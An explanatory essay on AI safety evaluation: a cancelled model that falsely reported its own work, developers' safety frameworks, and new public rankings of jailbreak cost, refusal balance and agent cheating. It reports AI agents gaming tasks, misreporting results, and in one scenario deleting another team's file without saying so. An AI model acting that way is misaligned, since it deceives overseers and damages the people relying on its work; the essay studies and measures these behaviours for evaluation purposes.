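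A reader replied under the article that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model. That is true but incomplete. Nobody needs to force a company to sell a product it considers unsafe, so Jackson's argument applies much more strongly to releases such as GPT-6.2, where an independent body might have decided differently. The US government can already intervene, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but that was after the model had gone on sale. Assessing every model before release would be more predictable, provided the assessors had the skill and access to do it well.

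Some people suspected a publicity stunt, as Jackson had predicted, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. OpenAI had cooperated with the newspaper that broke the story, so it had some control over how the news came out. Jackson answers that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had started to react badly to talk about them. Telling customers that its newest model lies about its work would also be an odd way for the company to advertise a work tool. The motive can't be proved either way, but the cancellation kept the model off the market.

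The decision hurt OpenAI commercially, though the loss is hard to quantify. OpenAI lost a major announcement on the eve of DevDay, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and took the lead in a prominent ranking, while OpenAI's next large model was still three weeks away. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead, but there are no public scores to check this against.

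### What safety frameworks require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not by itself have forced the company to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for being dishonest. The framework ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). GPT-6.2 Astra reached the highest threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity and the second highest, High, in the other two areas, and OpenAI released it with safeguards.

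Honesty and respect for limits matter indirectly, because OpenAI has to protect against harmful hacking by the model itself as well as by its users, and this is much harder if a model highly skilled at hacking ignores its instructions. After GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI began requiring models of that class to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. It also encrypted the stored models and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. These steps are much more specific than the promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

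The framework still leaves the most important judgements to OpenAI and gives no outsider a veto. An internal staff group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides.

In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

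The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

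The argument for such clauses is sensible. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing the same help, and it may lose the customers and influence that let it push for better rules. But a second unprotected model does add risk, because it reaches more people and may be better at different tasks. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, just when it has the most to gain from deciding that they aren't. OpenAI's conditions make the clause harder to abuse. The most useful condition is the duty to announce any adjustment, because outsiders can see whether the company has met it.

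The clauses concern severe harms, so they don't directly govern a model that misreports its work. Companies face the same competitive pressure there, but no published condition limits how they respond. If a company has never published its threshold for honesty, it can quietly lower that threshold when a rival sells a more capable but less honest agent.

OpenAI has since said that new safety requirements may slow its releases. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its next major upgrade by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the company had meant to launch. That is a short wait for customers but a long one given that OpenAI had planned to replace its best model after one or two months.

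## Public rankings that score safeguards alongside capability

OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, so nobody could compare them with other companies' results. In the second half of 2026, three outside organisations began publishing their own comparisons. FAR.AI ranks models by what it costs to break their safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat, among other things. Artificial Analysis scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

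Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that benchmarking of responsible behaviour isn't keeping up. An older, similarly named project, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has experts grade whole companies from A to F rather than rank individual models.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. The index combines five tests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, come from public benchmarks. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse a request when someone disguises it in common ways.

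The index compares models' responses to harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything that mentions explosives. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark already did this. It gives each harmful prompt its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer provides usable help. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the harm score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes. A vague answer therefore counts as less harmful than a complete set of instructions.

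OR-Bench has one set of sensitive but harmless prompts and another of toxic ones. How a tester detects refusals can affect the result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a release of results for 26 models, detects them by searching for stock refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it would count a model as having answered if it changed the subject without using one of those phrases.

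The first version of the Safety Index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation, ideological preference and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Sycophancy, deception and non-consensual sexual images are planned for later versions. The index would therefore have missed GPT-4o's flattery, DeepSeek's official line on Chinese politics and GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its own work. The launch article begins with recent incidents in which AI models caused harm while pursuing a goal, but this version doesn't test for that either.

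Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters they include. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. CAISI defends its tests of Chinese models with the same argument.

The argument is sound for attackers but not for a business that plans to run an open model behind a good filter, because the index will make the model look less safe than the finished product. MLCommons, an industry consortium with its own safety benchmark, serves buyers better by listing some models twice, once on their own and once as part of a complete system, and telling readers to use the grade for the version they will run.

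Open models do much worse in tests of this kind. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with hacking. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

### How the weighting can change the order

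The Safety Index combines two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses (*R*) and the share of harmless requests that it answers (*C*). It gives more weight to refusals because the harms are so serious. If the score is an ordinary weighted average, it equals

*wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*

where *w* is the weight on refusals. Two older Claude models show how much the choice of *w* can matter. On FORTRESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a harm score of 12.96 and refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was more permissive, with a harm score of 24.37 and a refusal rate of 5.04%. The table treats 100 minus the harm score as *R* and uses illustrative weights.

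| Weight on refusals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.0 | 85.3 | 50.0 |
| 67% | 84.3 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| 75% | 85.0 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
| 90% | 86.2 | 77.6 | 90.0 |

The permissive model scores higher when the weights are equal, but the cautious one overtakes it once refusals count for more than about 58% of the score. Above 86%, a model that refuses everything beats both. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two rates instead of adding them, would prevent this by giving that model a score of zero.

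No single weight suits every buyer. A company that makes a homework app for children may prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile, while a firm that investigates terrorist financing would find it frustrating. Such buyers would learn more from the two separate rates than from the combined score.

### What it costs to break a model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, instead of reporting a refusal rate, which is an average over the prompts that the tester chose. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI built a toolkit that generates attacks automatically, ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions, and calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would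 pay.

| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | above $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above $14,000, none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |

The result for Grok 4.5 can be consistent with xAI's model card, which reported that only 0.73% of the company's own collection of jailbreaks worked. Suppose 7 attacks out of 1,000 work on every request and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.7%, but an attacker who tries them in random order will, on average, find a working one after about 125 attempts and can then reuse it.

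The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, and it partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. If each attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected cost of finding a jailbreak is *c*/*q*. After *N* failures in a row, a tester can be about 95% confident that *q* is below 3/*N*, which would put the expected cost above *cN*/3. A tester who spent twice as much without success could double this limit, although the model would be no safer. For the same reason, the leaderboard can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

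FAR.AI also acknowledges that it held back some attacks and that its main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The dollar amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would charge for one.

The cost of a jailbreak also doesn't reflect how a model handles harmless requests, which is a more serious omission for judging the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A model that refused everything would be impossible to break. At the time, Fable 5's filters were sending almost all biology questions to an older model, so its impressive result came partly from filtering that made it less useful to biologists.

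Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists popular kinds of attack, alone and in combination, that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already defend against, so the standard is achievable. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with known methods.

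FAR.AI argues that the models with the weakest safeguards matter most, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. That is right for information any frontier model can supply, such as how to make a known poison. It is less true for tasks that only the most capable model can do, where that model's own safeguards matter more.

### How often agents cheat

Jailbreak tests measure what a model does for a malicious user. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on the same day as the Safety Index, also measures what agents do when the user has no harmful intent. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

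In the test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

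| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

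These scenarios are mostly ordinary office and programming tasks, so a single cheat may do little damage. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about more important work. Some experimental support comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

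Cheating also makes capability scores less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability tests, and warns that a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. If a model passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks but cheats on a tenth of those, its real score is 54%. So a developer that trains its model not to cheat may see its score fall even though the model is no less capable.

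Gray Swan's tests of weapons safeguards can tell apart models that FORTRESS can't. The last two columns of this table show how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeded.

| Model | FORTRESS harm score | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.4 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.2 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16.0 | 2.3% | 3.3% |

On FORTRESS, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is well within the margins of error. On Gray Swan's tests, Neon's safeguards failed four times as often as Astra's for chemical weapons and twice as often for biological ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, still has a slightly lower FORTRESS harm score (12.96) than any of the three, partly because it refused so much. FORTRESS uses single prompts, some of which have been public since 2025. Gray Swan also uses conversations over several turns, and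 it draws material from public contests in which it pays people to break models. Gray Swan's newer attacks are probably a better guide to what a determined person could do today.

### Whether more capable models are more robust

Artificial Analysis also plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index, so readers can look for models that do well on both. A second chart plots only the refusal rate, so an overcautious model looks as good as one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Charts like these raise the question of whether safeguards improve by themselves as models become more capable.

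Models that perform better on a task also tend to answer more consistently when its questions are reworded. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six sets of classification questions. They took 100 questions from each set and asked each one in 24 ways, changing the wording, the examples in the prompt or the randomness of the answer, or adding noise. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across all the models and tests, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

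Consistency depends partly on accuracy, since a model that is always right is always consistent. If its attempts were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would answer only about 38% of the questions correctly all 24 times. On a set of film reviews, the models scored 95–97% and were consistent on 81–94% of the questions, far more than this calculation predicts. They seem to have learned the task itself rather than one phrasing of the question.

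Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into robustness as a separate goal, but their results don't support this for safeguards. They measured whether a model gives the same answer to fixed variations, whereas an attacker keeps searching for a variation that works. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request for dangerous help, but nearly every simple attack worked on it. Even in the classification tests, two models with nearly equal scores could differ a lot in consistency. On one set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored one point apart but were consistent on 78% and 56% of the questions, respectively.

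Ren and colleagues raised a different worry about such correlations in an earlier study, *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each model a general capability score and compared it with the model's results on many safety benchmarks. Scores on several of those benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Other benchmarks, such as those for sycophancy, did not follow this pattern. The team recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability.

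Safety results don't always agree with each other or with capability scores. The table gives the percentage of safe responses from each of the five language models that Ma and colleagues compared in January 2026.

| Model | Standard tests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2% | 33.4% |
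| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.16 across all five models, but 0.94 without Grok. With so few models, one unusual or mistaken result can decide whether the two kinds of safety seem to go together. The comparison may also be unfair to Qwen3-VL, because Ma and colleagues used another Qwen model to remove the easy prompts from three of the five standard tests. The remaining prompts were therefore ones that were hard for a related model.

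### Why a correlation can hide a trade-off

Even a strong correlation between capability and safety wouldn't show that a developer can raise one without lowering the other. Suppose each of three developers could release either of two versions of its model, with these invented capability and safety scores.

| Developer | Version tuned for capability | Version tuned for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 and 50 | 36 and 60 |
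| Medium | 50 and 65 | 46 and 75 |
| Large | 60 and 80 | 56 and 90 |

If all three developers release the version tuned for capability, or all three release the version tuned for safety, the more capable models are also the safer ones, and the correlation is perfect. But each developer still has to give up 4 points of capability to gain 10 points of safety. The correlation arises because the large developer has more money, staff and data, which raise both scores. To find the trade-off, a researcher has to change the safeguards on a single model, as the safety-tax experiments do and as the comparison of Claude Fable with Claude Mythos does for filters.

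Artificial Analysis' charts also compare more and less capable models under different test conditions. When it announced version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the top closed model at 58 and the top model in its open-weight category at 46. The Safety Index tests closed models with their filters and open models without. If every model were equally safe without filters, the closed models would still score higher on safety because of theirs. Since they also score higher on intelligence, the chart would make it look as if intelligence brings safety.

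### Training for the test, sponsors and buyers

Developers can train for a safety score just as they can for a capability score. Four of the Safety Index's five tests come from public benchmarks, so a developer could teach a model or filter to recognise their prompts. Artificial Analysis has done more to protect its capability ranking, 60% of which now relies on private questions or answers. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private. Keeping items private helps, but a developer can still train against similar attacks. Grok 4.6 improved greatly on xAI's own jailbreaks but got worse on a public test.

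The problem is harder for tests of an agent's conduct. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. To answer that, outsiders would need to know how a company trained its model, which a ranking can't show.

Some of the organisations behind the rankings have commercial interests in the results. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and had support from more than twenty other partners. Several of these companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, NAVER and AI21, make models, and others, such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, sell security products. Industry partners also identified the harms that the first version covers. Nothing suggests that they influenced any model's score, but the choice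 of harms can also affect the order. Scale AI and Gray Swan are partners too and publish their own rankings, so these rankings are less independent of each other than they appear. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports broader doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

It is also unclear whether buyers of AI models consider these rankings. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help them choose, and Gray Swan wants the same for its tracker, but both were only days old in early December. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines how AI companies, rather than their customers, respond to outside evaluations. The earlier record isn't encouraging, since large distributors kept selling Grok after both of its scandals.

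FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet its minimum standard. That would give developers a direct financial reason to meet it, and it would affect the weakest models most. The requirement would also need a limit on over-refusal, like the one in China's tests. Otherwise, a company could qualify by selling the government a model that refuses too much.
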